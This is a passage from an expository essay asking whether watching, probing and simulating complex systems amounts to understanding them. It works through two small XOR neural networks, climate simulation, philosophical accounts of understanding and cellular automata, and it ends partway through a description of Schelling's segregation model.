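# Does watching, probing and simulating a system amount to understanding it? Complex systems and neural networks

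## The question, and the terms it needs

Some systems, such as the atmosphere and the large neural networks behind today's AI systems, are too complicated for anyone to work out on paper what they will do. People instead watch them run, change a part and see what happens, make pictures of their inner states, and build computer models that imitate them. After enough of this, a person can often predict what the system will do next. Philosophers of science, climate scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether that person understands the system, or whether understanding also requires an explanation of why the system behaves as it does. This question is about the human investigator's understanding, not about whether an AI system itself understands anything.

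### Two networks that agree on four inputs

Two networks, A and B, illustrate the disagreement and are small enough to check by hand. Each takes two numbers, x1 and x2, computes two intermediate numbers, h1 and h2, and combines those into an output. The expression max(0, z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

- Network A: h1 = max(0, x1 + x2); h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1); output = h1 − 2 × h2
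- Network B: h1 = max(0, x1 − x2); h2 = max(0, x2 − x1); output = h1 + h2

The table gives their outputs, with h2 ablated in the last two columns. Ablating h2 means removing it by holding it at 0 whatever the inputs are.

| Input (x1, x2) | A | B | A without h2 | B without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
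| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Networks A and B both compute exclusive or (XOR) on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, giving 1 when the two numbers differ and 0 when they match. They give different outputs on (2, 0). Both networks have a part called h2, but removing it makes A wrong on (1, 1) and B wrong on (0, 1).

This is because they do different things. A adds its inputs. Its h1 is the total, and its h2 stays at 0 until the total passes 1. Above that, the −2 in the last step lowers the output, so a total of 2 gives 0. B compares its inputs instead. Its h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, its h2 is the amount by which x2 exceeds x1, and the output is the distance between the two inputs.

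Suppose an investigator has watched A run on the four ordinary inputs. B would have given her the same four results.

Most people would infer from those results that the output is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they don't. This rule lets her predict correctly whenever the inputs are 0s and 1s. On (2, 0) it gives 1, which is wrong for both networks. Watching A on a wider range of inputs would lead her to a better rule: add the inputs, then give the total if it is at most 1 and 2 minus the total otherwise. That rule is correct for every pair of inputs that are zero or above. But it doesn't mention h1 or h2, so she can't use it to predict what A would do with h2 removed.

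That is a what-if question, one about what would happen if some part, input or condition were different. She could prepare for such questions by experiment. There are four ways to ablate A (neither part, either one, or both), and with four inputs that makes sixteen results to write down. Even the complete list leaves many what-if questions unanswered. If she replaces A's h2 with max(0, x1 + 2 × x2 − 2), the new part has the same value as the old one on the four ordinary inputs, so all sixteen results stay the same, but the output on (2, 0) changes from 0 to 2.

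Given the formulas, she can answer any what-if question about A by arithmetic. But she might do the arithmetic without noticing that h2 is there to cancel the total when both inputs are 1, and she would have to notice that to say why A gives 0 on (1, 1). B also gives 0 on (1, 1), but for a different reason, which is that neither number exceeds the other.

There are four achievements to distinguish: having watched a system, being able to predict it, being able to answer what-if questions about it, and being able to say why it behaves as it does. Not everyone would separate the last two. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability that people show by controlling, predicting or explaining a thing, and takes explanations to be answers to what-if questions. On that view, an investigator who can answer enough varied what-if questions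 about A has little left to achieve. Ylikoski does separate explaining from predicting and controlling, because a person may predict or control a thing using knowledge she cannot put into words, and science requires that knowledge to be put into words.

### Where the inside of a network comes from

The elements of a neural network are its units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, its weight for that input, adds the results together with one further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function such as max(0, z). What comes out is the unit's activation. Units that stand between the inputs and the output form a hidden layer, so h1 and h2 are hidden units. Network A is in fact a standard teaching example, with the weights that Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, print in their chapter on neural networks. (Their version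 applies max(0, z) to the output as well, which changes nothing in the table.)

The hidden layer is needed because a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. A unit of the simple kind they studied in effect draws a straight line across the plane of possible inputs and gives 1 on one side and 0 on the other. No straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. A hidden layer solves this by moving the points. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in A the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same pair of activations, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. After that merger, a straight line is enough. In B those two inputs stay apart, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) merge instead. Someone who plotted the hidden activations for the four inputs could therefore tell A from B, which she could not do from the outputs alone.

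Jurafsky and Martin chose A's weights themselves, but in a working network the weights come from training. The developers start with small random weights and collect examples for which they know the correct output. They also pick a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. These two steps are repeated many times.

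Nothing in this procedure concerns adding or comparing. If the examples are the four ordinary inputs and the loss is the distance between the output and the correct answer, A's weights and B's weights both give a loss of zero, so which sort of network the developers get depends on the random start and the details of the training. The trained network can also be hard to interpret. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only six hidden units on XOR and found many incompatible explanations of it that passed the field's usual tests.

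In this sense, the makers of a network do not design its inner workings. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's developers design the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that result, and describes the product as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Larger networks are much harder to decipher. Network A has six weights and three biases, while the models that OpenAI describes have billions of weights, and each neuron in an ordinary network of that kind connects to thousands of others. The investigator's list of ablations also becomes unmanageable, because two hidden units can be on or off in four combinations, while a hundred units have more than 10^30.

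Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to read such networks anyway. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper cites the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. For A, a successful translation would be something like "add the inputs, then cancel the total if both are 1".

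### Watching, probing and simulating

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort the field's methods by whether the researcher interferes. Some methods only observe: the researcher plots weights or activations, or traces how information passes through the network. Others intervene, by altering the network or its inputs to find out what causes what. Probing, in the broad sense, means intervening like this, so that ablating h2 is a probe and so is trying (2, 0). (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for something narrower, training a small classifier to read information off a network's activations. That is a different technique.)

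Climate scientists have the same two options, but they can't switch off part of the atmosphere, so they switch off part of a model instead. In *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate*, the philosopher Wendy Parker describes researchers "turning off" a physical process in a computer model, or changing the value of a parameter, and comparing the runs with and without the change. They do this because the climate system has many interacting processes, which makes causes hard to identify by observation alone.

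A computer simulation is a program that works out step by step how a modelled system changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) distinguishes this narrow meaning from a broad one that includes choosing a model, programming it, displaying the results and justifying the conclusions. Often the model is a set of equations that nobody can solve exactly, and the program approximates the solution in small steps. Other simulations have no overall equations. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference about how many of its neighbours should share its colour. After several rounds of applying the rules, the board had separated by colour, even when the preference was mild. Anyone can watch this happen, but explaining why a mild preference is enough takes more thought.

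A person who runs a simulation might want to understand the simulation itself or the system it represents. Parker notes that atmospheric scientists often try to explain a storm or record snowfall that occurred in a simulation, usually as a step towards explaining real ones. They must then apply what they learned about the model to the atmosphere, and the model may be wrong. Researchers who study a trained network don't need this step, because the program they run is the thing they want to understand. They do need it if they study a simplified model of the network instead.

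Visualisation means turning the numbers into images. A weather simulation yields a value for every variable at every grid point and time step, far more than anyone could read, so scientists plot and animate the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that designers often make these displays resemble the output of a scientific instrument, so the simulation appears to be measuring something.

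People can also simulate a system without a computer. In mental simulation, a person imagines the system in motion and notes what happens. For example, she might imagine x1 rising from 0 to 2 while x2 stays at 0. In A the output rises to 1 and falls back to 0, while in B it keeps rising. Someone who can do this has an internal model of the network, which is a mental representation she can run or vary to predict what the network will do.

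Accounts of understanding disagree about how much an internal model matters. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* argues that people come to understand a phenomenon by developing mental models that contain the right causal and logical properties. Ylikoski accepts that having such a model may well be among the causes of understanding, but denies that it is the same thing as understanding. He argues that people judge whether someone understands something by what she can do, which is also their only way of telling whether her mental model is correct.

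### Two kinds of understanding, and the feeling of having it

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding". Parker finds that scientists use it for two different goals in the literature on weather and climate.

One goal is to understand why something occurs, such as why severe thunderstorms in the central United States sometimes split in two, or why New York City got a record snowfall last Thursday rather than the usual amount. A scientist reaches this goal by finding an accurate explanation, and perhaps also grasping it. The explanation is nearly always causal, describing how certain forces, processes and conditions together produced the phenomenon. Any information that narrows down the possible explanations is progress, even if the explanation is still incomplete.

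The other goal is to understand a complex system, such as a hurricane or the climate as a whole. Parker describes this understanding as a mixture of knowledge and know-how. The scientist knows facts about how the system is built and how it develops, and can combine them to answer new questions correctly, especially questions about what a change to the system would do. Meteorologists often record the knowledge in a "conceptual model", typically a diagram of the main parts and stages with some accompanying text. A scientific community can have more or less of this kind of understanding, but never finishes acquiring it.

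The two kinds of understanding are connected, because knowing why storms split is part of understanding storms. But a person can know a great deal about a system, and answer many questions about it, and still be unable to answer a particular "why" question. In the small example, "why does A give 0 on (1, 1)?" is a question about understanding-why, and one sentence answers it. Finding out how well she understands A takes a longer examination, with (2, 0) and the ablations on the paper.

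A perfect simulation also doesn't settle why something happened. In a passage quoted by Parker, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz imagined in 1960 an exact numerical simulation of a hurricane and said that we might still be justified in asking why the hurricane formed. The answer that the laws of physics required it, given the earlier conditions, might not satisfy us, because we knew that before running the simulation.

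Satisfaction is a poor guide, though, because the sense of understanding, the feeling of having understood, can be present when understanding is absent. J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, observes that scientists and laypeople alike take the feeling as a sign that an explanation is good, but argues that a good explanation need not produce it and a bad one can. Ylikoski thinks the feeling is still useful because people can use it to judge when they know enough to stop looking. It can be worth having even if it is often wrong, as psychologists have found it is when people rate how well they could explain everyday devices. The investigator who hit on "1 if the inputs differ" very likely felt that she understood. She would have felt the same about either network, and she would have been wrong about both on (2, 0).

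## What philosophers say understanding requires

Philosophers have proposed several standards for understanding, which are easier to compare when applied to the same person. Suppose an operator has worked for years with a machine whose plans are lost. She has run it under many conditions, swapped its parts and switched some of them off. She can usually predict what it will do next, even after some changes she has never tried, but she cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

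This description fits two different operators. One knows what causes what inside the machine but can't put it into words. The other has learned which results go with which settings but doesn't know what produces them. They might make equally good predictions for years.

### Grasping a correct explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Michael Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. He takes an explanation to be a set of propositions with a certain structure, though philosophers disagree about what that structure is. Carl Hempel thought it was a deductive argument from laws of nature to the thing explained, while others look for a description of a causal process. Strevens wants his view to work with any of these accounts. Whichever is right,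 the person must grasp both that the propositions are true and how they fit together.

Strevens says "grasp" because he thinks knowing an explanation isn't enough for understanding. Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets orbit. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's. She knows every piece of the explanation, but he argues that if she can't see how Kepler's laws follow, she doesn't understand why the planets obey them.

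The explanation must also be correct. Some creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of this story and feel they understand the canyon, but hardly anyone else would say they do. This strongly supports the simple view, because it shows that a coherent story and a feeling of insight are not enough for understanding.

Scientists do learn from models that are literally false, such as the ideal gas model, which leaves out the long-range forces between molecules. This looks like a problem, but Strevens replies that such models are true when properly interpreted. On his interpretation, the ideal gas model means that those forces make no difference to whether Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, is approximately true. The flood story has no similar interpretation that would make it true.

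Kareem Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, also ties understanding to correct explanations but asks for less. Students who have memorised an explanation have some understanding, he thinks, and they get more by learning further details and better explanations. This has the advantage of doing without grasping, which Strevens admits he can't define. (He says its nature is perhaps the deepest question in philosophy.)

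It is less clear whether understanding consists only of knowledge. *Is Understanding Reducible?* discusses two people who both know that faulty wiring burned down a house. One heard it from a reliable source. The other worked it out at the scene, using her experience as an electrician, and she seems to understand the fire better. Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that she simply knows more, such as how wires become faulty. The article objects that some of what goes into understanding falls short of knowledge. A historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed draws on very many beliefs and assumptions, and it is hard to believe that she knows all of them to be true.

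By Strevens's standard, the operator who grasps the causes may understand why the machine behaves as it does, even though she can't put it into words. The operator who has only learned which results go with which settings does not understand why, however well she predicts the results.

### Understanding without words

Peter Lipton's essay "Understanding Without Explanation" (2009) is the main challenge to the view that understanding requires an explanation. Lipton proposed that understanding is the benefit we get from an explanation, rather than the explanation itself. The benefits he listed are knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible, and of how different phenomena fit one pattern. If we can get any of these another way, we can have understanding without an explanation.

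One of Lipton's examples is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop, move backwards against the stars for a couple of months, then carry on as before. A person who plays with an orrery can see that this happens when Earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars. Lipton thought she might then understand the backward motion but be unable to explain it in words, and would have to demonstrate it with the orrery.

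Lipton made the same claim about a scientist who becomes expert at using a complicated machine. She has picked up causal information that she may not be able to state. Lipton held that an explanation has to be explicit, so he concluded that she has understanding without an explanation. She closely resembles the operator who knows the causes.

Strevens accepts that the orrery user understands, but he thinks she also has an explanation. He argues that a person can grasp a proposition without being able to state it, so she can have an explanation that someone else could put into words even though she can't.

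Khalifa instead poses a dilemma about whether explaining requires words. Dan knows that flipping a switch makes an object oscillate, but he has no words for the switch or the oscillation. Emily knows the same thing and can say it in English. If explaining requires words, then Emily understands more than Dan, because she also knows that certain English sentences describe this causal fact. Having an explanation therefore remains the ideal. If explaining doesn't require words, then Dan may have an explanation too. Khalifa supports this with a third person, Fred, who can't speak but plainly gives an explanation when he describes the switch in sign language. Dan could flip the switch to show an audience how the object works, and it is hard to say what makes his gestures so different from Fred's.

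The second half of this argument is better. Emily knows things about English that Dan doesn't, but it isn't obvious that this makes her understand the oscillator better. Khalifa points out that students are rarely convincing when they complain that their essays don't reflect the depth of their understanding. That is a good reason to doubt people who say they understand something they can't express, but it doesn't apply to Dan, because Khalifa tells us what Dan knows.

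Lipton also gave examples that don't depend on someone lacking the words. In one, the boxer Malloy has agreed to lose to Wilson in the tenth round, but Wilson knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thought that a spectator who knew only about the fix could understand why Wilson won. Strevens replies that this spectator has the wrong explanation. Strevens seems right, since without the fix Wilson would still have landed the punch and won.

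Galileo provides another example. Suppose heavier objects fall faster, and a light object is tied to a heavy one. The light one should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone. But the pair is also heavier than the heavy object, so it should fall faster. The contradiction shows that heavier objects don't fall faster, and Lipton thought it let us understand why without knowing the physics of gravity. Strevens argues that the listener does rely on some physics, by tacitly assuming that a rope between two objects doesn't change how they fall. If that assumption is part of the correct explanation, the listener has grasped part of an explanation; otherwise, she only has the impression of understanding.

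Lipton's case for the orrery is stronger than these two, but it applies only to people who have learned the causes. Handling a thing doesn't guarantee learning what causes its behavior. As Khalifa notes, far more people can ride a bicycle than understand the physics that makes it possible.

### Seeing what follows without calculating

Other philosophers think of understanding as a skill. The idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who said he understood an equation if he could work out what its solution would be like without solving it. Richard Feynman repeated the remark in a passage that the blog *physics by seat of pants* (2009) reproduces. He was warning that someone can master the mathematics of Maxwell's equations, the basic equations of electricity and magnetism, without understanding the physics.

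*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (Henk de Regt and Dieks, 2003; journal article 2005) developed a general criterion of this kind for theories. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms "without performing exact calculations", according to the later wording given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

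According to the kinetic theory, for example, a gas consists of moving particles that exert pressure by hitting the walls of their container. If you heat the gas, the particles speed up and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. Network A allows the same kind of reasoning. Above a total of 1, its second term subtracts two for every one that the first term adds, so the output must start to fall. Anyone who sees this in the formulas has met Dirac's test for A, at least on that point.

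De Regt includes skill in his account of understanding because theories don't produce explanations by themselves. As Forgione (2024) summarises the argument in *Feynman diagrams*, scientists have to build a model that connects the theory to the phenomenon, using approximations and idealisations that the theory doesn't determine. Someone without the skill to choose them can't use the theory to explain anything. De Regt therefore separates understanding a theory, which means being able to use it, from understanding a phenomenon, which means having an adequate explanation of it. He requires that the explanation rest on an intelligible theory, agree with observation and be consistent.

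What makes a theory usable depends on who uses it. Some physicists think best in pictures and others in algebra. In *Visualization as a tool for understanding*, de Regt (2014) therefore argues that picturing a process is an effective but not necessary tool for understanding it.

De Regt's main example from after the war is Feynman's diagrams, small drawings of lines meeting at points that physicists use to calculate how particles scatter off each other. In the late 1940s, these calculations were very complicated even for simple interactions between electrons and photons. Freeman Dyson, who was at Cornell with Feynman, recalls in Plus' *quantum pictures* that Feynman "just wrote down the pictures and then wrote down the answers". De Regt argues that the diagrams made the theory more intelligible to most physicists.

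Forgione objects that this reverses the history, because Feynman pictured the phenomena before he had a theory that other physicists could follow. When he presented his methods at a conference in Pennsylvania in 1948, the audience asked him to justify each step, and Niels Bohr objected to his drawing trajectories for small particles. The diagrams caught on only after Dyson proved in 1949 that Feynman's method was equivalent to its more mathematical rivals and wrote out rules for using it. So Dyson's rules, more than Feynman's own picturing, fit de Regt's description.

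Physicists also disagreed about what the diagrams showed. According to the historian David Kaiser in *Richard Feynman's Diagrams* (American Scientist), Feynman thought they showed what really happened in the quantum world. Dyson treated them as an aid to calculation. *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams* (Weingarten, 2025) reports that most philosophers of physics now side with Dyson and deny that a single diagram can represent a physical process, although physicists often use one as if it did. The calculations give the right answers on either view, so a picture can help people predict very well while they disagree about whether it shows what is going on.

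Some critics find de Regt's criteria too weak, and others find them too strong. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with observation, yet it is hard to see why it would give anyone understanding. Strevens thinks the criteria demand too much by requiring people to be able to construct an explanation themselves. Many people understand the tides although they could never have worked them out from the physics of gravity.

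Quantum mechanics seems to be a counterexample too. Physicists can often see what it implies without calculating, yet Feynman famously said that nobody understands it, as *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* notes. Strevens resolves much of this problem by distinguishing understanding why something is so from "understanding with" a theory, which is the ability to use it to explain other things. Physicists understand many things with general relativity, but nobody understands why mass affects space-time as that theory describes. Feynman may similarly have meant that nobody understands why the world behaves as quantum mechanics describes, even though physicists can use the theory to explain other things.

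The operator fails de Regt's test because he requires an explanation based on a theory, and she has none. She does have the foresight Dirac wanted, but about a machine instead of an equation. The philosopher Johannes Lenhard calls this ability to predict and control a system without theoretical insight "pragmatic understanding".

### Answering what-if questions with a model's help

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to draw correct what-if conclusions, which requires no special state of mind. A person understands the aspects of a phenomenon about which she can draw such conclusions. The more of them she can draw, and the more precise they are, the more she understands. An attraction of this account is that we can test whether someone understands, as a teacher does by asking a student questions.

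They take their view of explanation largely from the philosopher James Woodward. In this view, a description covers what regularly happens, while an explanation also covers what would happen if things were different. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, so we can use it to predict one. Someone who also knows that pushing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm knows more than that regularity.

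Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also hold that every request for an explanation contains a contrast. "Why does A give 0 on (1, 1)?" is incomplete until we specify the alternative to 0. If we mean 0 rather than 2, the answer is that h2 was working, because A gives 2 without it. If we mean 0 rather than the 1 that A gives on (0, 1), the answer is that the inputs add up to 2 instead of 1. An investigator with a record of her ablations can give the first answer even if she has never seen the formulas. So a person may be able to answer more "why" questions than she realises.

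The account becomes more controversial when people get help from models. In Schelling's model of segregation, one can easily guess that the two groups will separate if everyone wants to be in the majority. But if people only want to avoid being in a small minority, say less than a third of their neighbourhood, the outcome is harder to guess. Each move changes both the neighbourhood a person leaves and the one they join, which may make somebody else want to move, and nobody can follow the whole chain of moves in their head. With a chessboard or a computer program, researchers can see that the groups still separate, and can vary the preferences to see what changes.

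Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that the researcher and her model reason as one system, and that it is this system that understands segregation. They draw on the theory of extended cognition, which holds that tools such as pen and paper can be part of a person's thinking. They know their conclusion sounds odd, but they think this is only because people confuse understanding with the feeling of understanding.

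A harder problem is what this implies about the person. Imagine someone who types questions into a program she can't follow and reads out the answers, which are always correct. She and the program together would understand a great deal, but most of us would hesitate to say that she does. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski partly answer this by distinguishing understanding a model from understanding the world with its help. To understand a model, a person must be able to get results out of it, adapt it to new situations and judge which parts matter most. Someone who only reads out answers can do little of this.

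The model's answers may also be wrong about the world. A segregation model may leave out housing agencies, which can matter a lot in an actual city. A researcher who applies the model's results to Chicago is then assuming that the omission doesn't matter there, and that assumption appears nowhere in the program.

On this view, the operator understands her machine to the extent that she can correctly answer what-if questions about it, even though she can't give a general reason for her answers.

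### Having a model in the head

Other philosophers think understanding consists of having an internal model. Gibbions (2000) argued that understanding a subject is like knowing your way around a place, and that both require something like a map. Such a map would let a resident find another way to the station when a street closes, while a visitor who had only memorised one route would be lost.

Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account is similar but more flexible. He holds that a person understands a thing if she could modify her mental representation of it in small ways, and if the modified versions would let her draw useful conclusions about the thing or act on it effectively. How useful these versions must be depends on the context, so a driver and a mechanic may both understand the same car by different standards.

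Freeborn (2026) gives a more recent version in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He mainly asks whether AI systems understand things, but he intends his definition to cover people too. It requires an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target system, has stable links to that system, and supports reliable predictions. Following Daniel Dennett, he counts a regularity as real if a description of it is more compact than a full list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance.

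Memorising results doesn't give someone understanding of this kind, because it compresses nothing. A person who has learned by heart the sixteen results from ablating A in every possible way on the four ordinary inputs has none, but a person who can produce all sixteen from one short rule has some. Understanding then grows as the model captures more of what depends on what and predicts well under more varied conditions.

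A person could meet this standard without knowing any causes. For example, the rule "when the barometer falls, expect a storm" is compact and predicts better than chance. Freeborn largely concedes this. He calls his account deliberately thin and doesn't claim it is enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding, especially those that involve explaining causes and mechanisms. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* avoids this problem by requiring the mental model to have the correct causal and logical properties.

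Kuorikoski and Ylikoski repeat Ylikoski's objection that we can check a mental model only by what its owner can do. They also see no reason why a model in the head should count for more than one on paper.

### Where they really disagree

The table gives each standard's result for the operator.

| Standard | Does the operator understand? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | Possibly | Whether she grasps the causes; she needn't state them |
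| Lipton | Yes, if she has learned causes | Whether her knowledge is causal |
| Khalifa | Yes, if she has learned causes, but she could understand more | How close she comes to knowing a good explanation |
| de Regt and Dieks | No | She has no theory to explain with |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | Partly | How many what-if questions she answers correctly |
| Wilkenfeld | Yes, in most contexts | Whether she can adapt her mental representation |
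| Freeborn | Yes, unless she has only memorised results | Whether her internal model is compact and reliable |

Some of this disagreement is about words, because people apply different standards when they say whether someone understands. *Is Understanding Reducible?* recommends comparing how well people understand instead. A school class and an academic seminar may have different standards for understanding why human behaviour affects the climate, but the academic understands it better than the pupil by either standard. If we compare the operator with a colleague who predicts just as well and can also give a correct causal explanation, nearly everyone in the table would say the colleague understands better. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would want to see that the explanation lets her answer further questions, which it usually would.

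People may also mean different things by "understanding". An operator can understand a machine as a whole without understanding why it stopped on a particular day. Strevens draws a similar distinction, accepting that understanding with a theory is an ability but holding that understanding why something happened means grasping an explanation.

The question of whether tacit causal knowledge is already an explanation is also mostly verbal. Lipton said it isn't because he reserved "explanation" for what someone has made explicit, while Strevens didn't restrict the word this way and said it is. They agree about what the orrery user knows and that she understands, and no further fact about her would settle their disagreement.

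Whether a particular person has causal knowledge, however, is a factual question. We could ask the orrery user what would happen if Earth and Mars took the same time to go round the sun. If she has seen that overtaking produces the backward motion, she can tell that the backward motion would not occur, and she can show this with her hands if she has no words for it. If she has only learned when to expect the backward motion, she will have to guess. Similar questions would help us tell the two operators apart better than asking them to explain themselves would.

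The disagreement about truth is harder to resolve, because agreeing on how to use the word "explanation" wouldn't settle whether a false theory that works is good enough for understanding. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and had the planets move on circles whose centres moved on other circles. It predicted the backward motion of Mars quite well. By Strevens's standard, Ptolemy's followers didn't understand that motion, because their explanation was incorrect. By de Regt's, they arguably did, because they could use their theory skilfully and it fitted what they could observe. Freeborn's definition would credit them with some understanding of where Mars appears in the sky. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would have to give a mixed answer, because the astronomers could correctly predict where Mars would appear next month but were wrong about what would happen if the Earth moved differently.

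Philosophers also disagree substantively about whose understanding counts. If the operator uses a simulation to make predictions, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski credit the understanding to her and the simulation together, while Strevens and the defenders of internal models consider only what she has in her mind. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest measuring the difference by comparing the what-if questions that people can answer correctly with and without the simulation. The score without the simulation matters most for judging what the human understands.

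## Systems that can only be known by running them

Comparing what a person can answer with and without a simulation assumes that she could learn to do without it, which may be impossible for some systems. If the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it or an exact copy, then perhaps someone who has watched it run understands it as fully as anyone can. This argument is easiest to assess for systems whose rules we know completely.

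### Two rules for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, each following the same rule based on its current state and those of its neighbours. The simplest kind is a single row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0). If a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of the two cells beside it, only 256 rules are possible. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied these rules in the 1980s and numbered them.

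Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. This is exclusive or again, applied to the neighbours. Under Rule 110, a dead cell becomes live if its right-hand neighbour is live, and a live cell dies only if both its neighbours are live. The table shows what happens to a single live cell under each rule.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
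| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000110000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001110000 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011010000 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 111110000 |

The two rules are about equally easy to apply, but Rule 90 has a shortcut. Let k be a cell's offset from the starting cell, negative to the left. Now count the routes from the starting cell to cell k that take t steps, moving one cell left or right each time. To end at k, a route must go right (t + k)/2 times, so the number of routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + k)/2), the number of ways to choose which steps go right. (If (t + k)/2 isn't a whole number between 0 and t, there are no routes and the cell is dead.)

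The number of routes to a cell is the sum of the numbers for its two neighbours one step earlier. That sum is odd exactly when one of those numbers is odd and the other is even, which is the same pattern as Rule 90. So a cell is live when its number of routes is odd, and its state is the remainder when C(t, (t + k)/2) is divided by 2. At t = 4, the cells at offsets −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes. Only the first and last numbers are odd, so only the two end cells are live, as in the table.

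The formula also works for distant steps. After 1,023 steps, all the relevant binomial coefficients are odd, which gives 1,024 live cells. One step later, all but the two at the ends are even, so only two cells are live. Someone who had only watched the row would probably be surprised by the drop. The shortcut also works for other starting rows, where a cell is live if it is live in an odd number of the patterns that each starting live cell would produce alone.

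Nobody has a comparable formula for Rule 110. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a starting row that encodes the program and its data. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no procedure can answer every question about the distant future of Rule 110 either. A general shortcut to its later steps would also be a shortcut for every computation it can carry out, and nobody has found one. Some starting rows are still easy to predict, such as a row of dead cells, which stays dead.

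### Behaviour that has no shortcut

Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no computation essentially simpler than the system's own step-by-step evolution can determine its behaviour. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, uses a closely related idea to define weak emergence. A large-scale property of a system built from small interacting parts, such as whether a pattern of cells keeps growing, is weakly emergent if it follows from the complete facts about the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation. Simulation here means any derivation that works through the local interactions step by step, which excludes the formula for Rule 90 because it skips the steps.

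Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Some patterns are easy to work out. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. But one pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and sends out gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. It would grow forever if it kept producing gliders, but people found by running it that the growth stops after 1,103 steps.

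Bedau insists that human limitations are not the reason these systems have to be run. Even an imaginary calculator enormously faster than any person would have to go through the steps. A system is of this kind only if no shortcut exists, including one that nobody has found yet.

This makes weak emergence hard to establish in a particular case. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) claims that, as far as anyone knows, all we can do with the R pentomino is run it. The later paper drops the qualification about what anyone knows and calls running it the only way. Conway proved that the Game of Life can carry out any computation, which rules out a method that works for every pattern, but there could still be a shortcut for the R pentomino. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes a different objection to Wilson (2013), that a definition based on what we can derive can only be about our knowledge, not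 the system itself. The objection makes little practical difference to a human investigator, who has to run the pattern either way.

Bedau concedes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand how it works, and can hide simpler explanations. Someone who has watched the R pentomino knows that it stops growing at step 1,103. But to find out what would have happened if one of the five cells had started in a different place, she has to run it again, because each run answers one what-if question and usually helps little with the next.

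### Explaining a pattern by growing it

Some social scientists are more hopeful about what running a system can explain. They build agent-based models, which are simulations of many individuals who each follow their own rules. Schelling's model of segregation is an early example, and anyone can run a version of it with coins:

1. Scatter pennies and dimes over a chessboard, leaving some squares empty. The coins stand for two groups of people.
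2. Choose a threshold. For example, a coin is content if at least a third of its neighbours, the coins on the squares around it, are of its own kind.
3. Find a coin that isn't content and move it to an empty square where it would be.
4. Repeat until every coin is content or has nowhere better to go.

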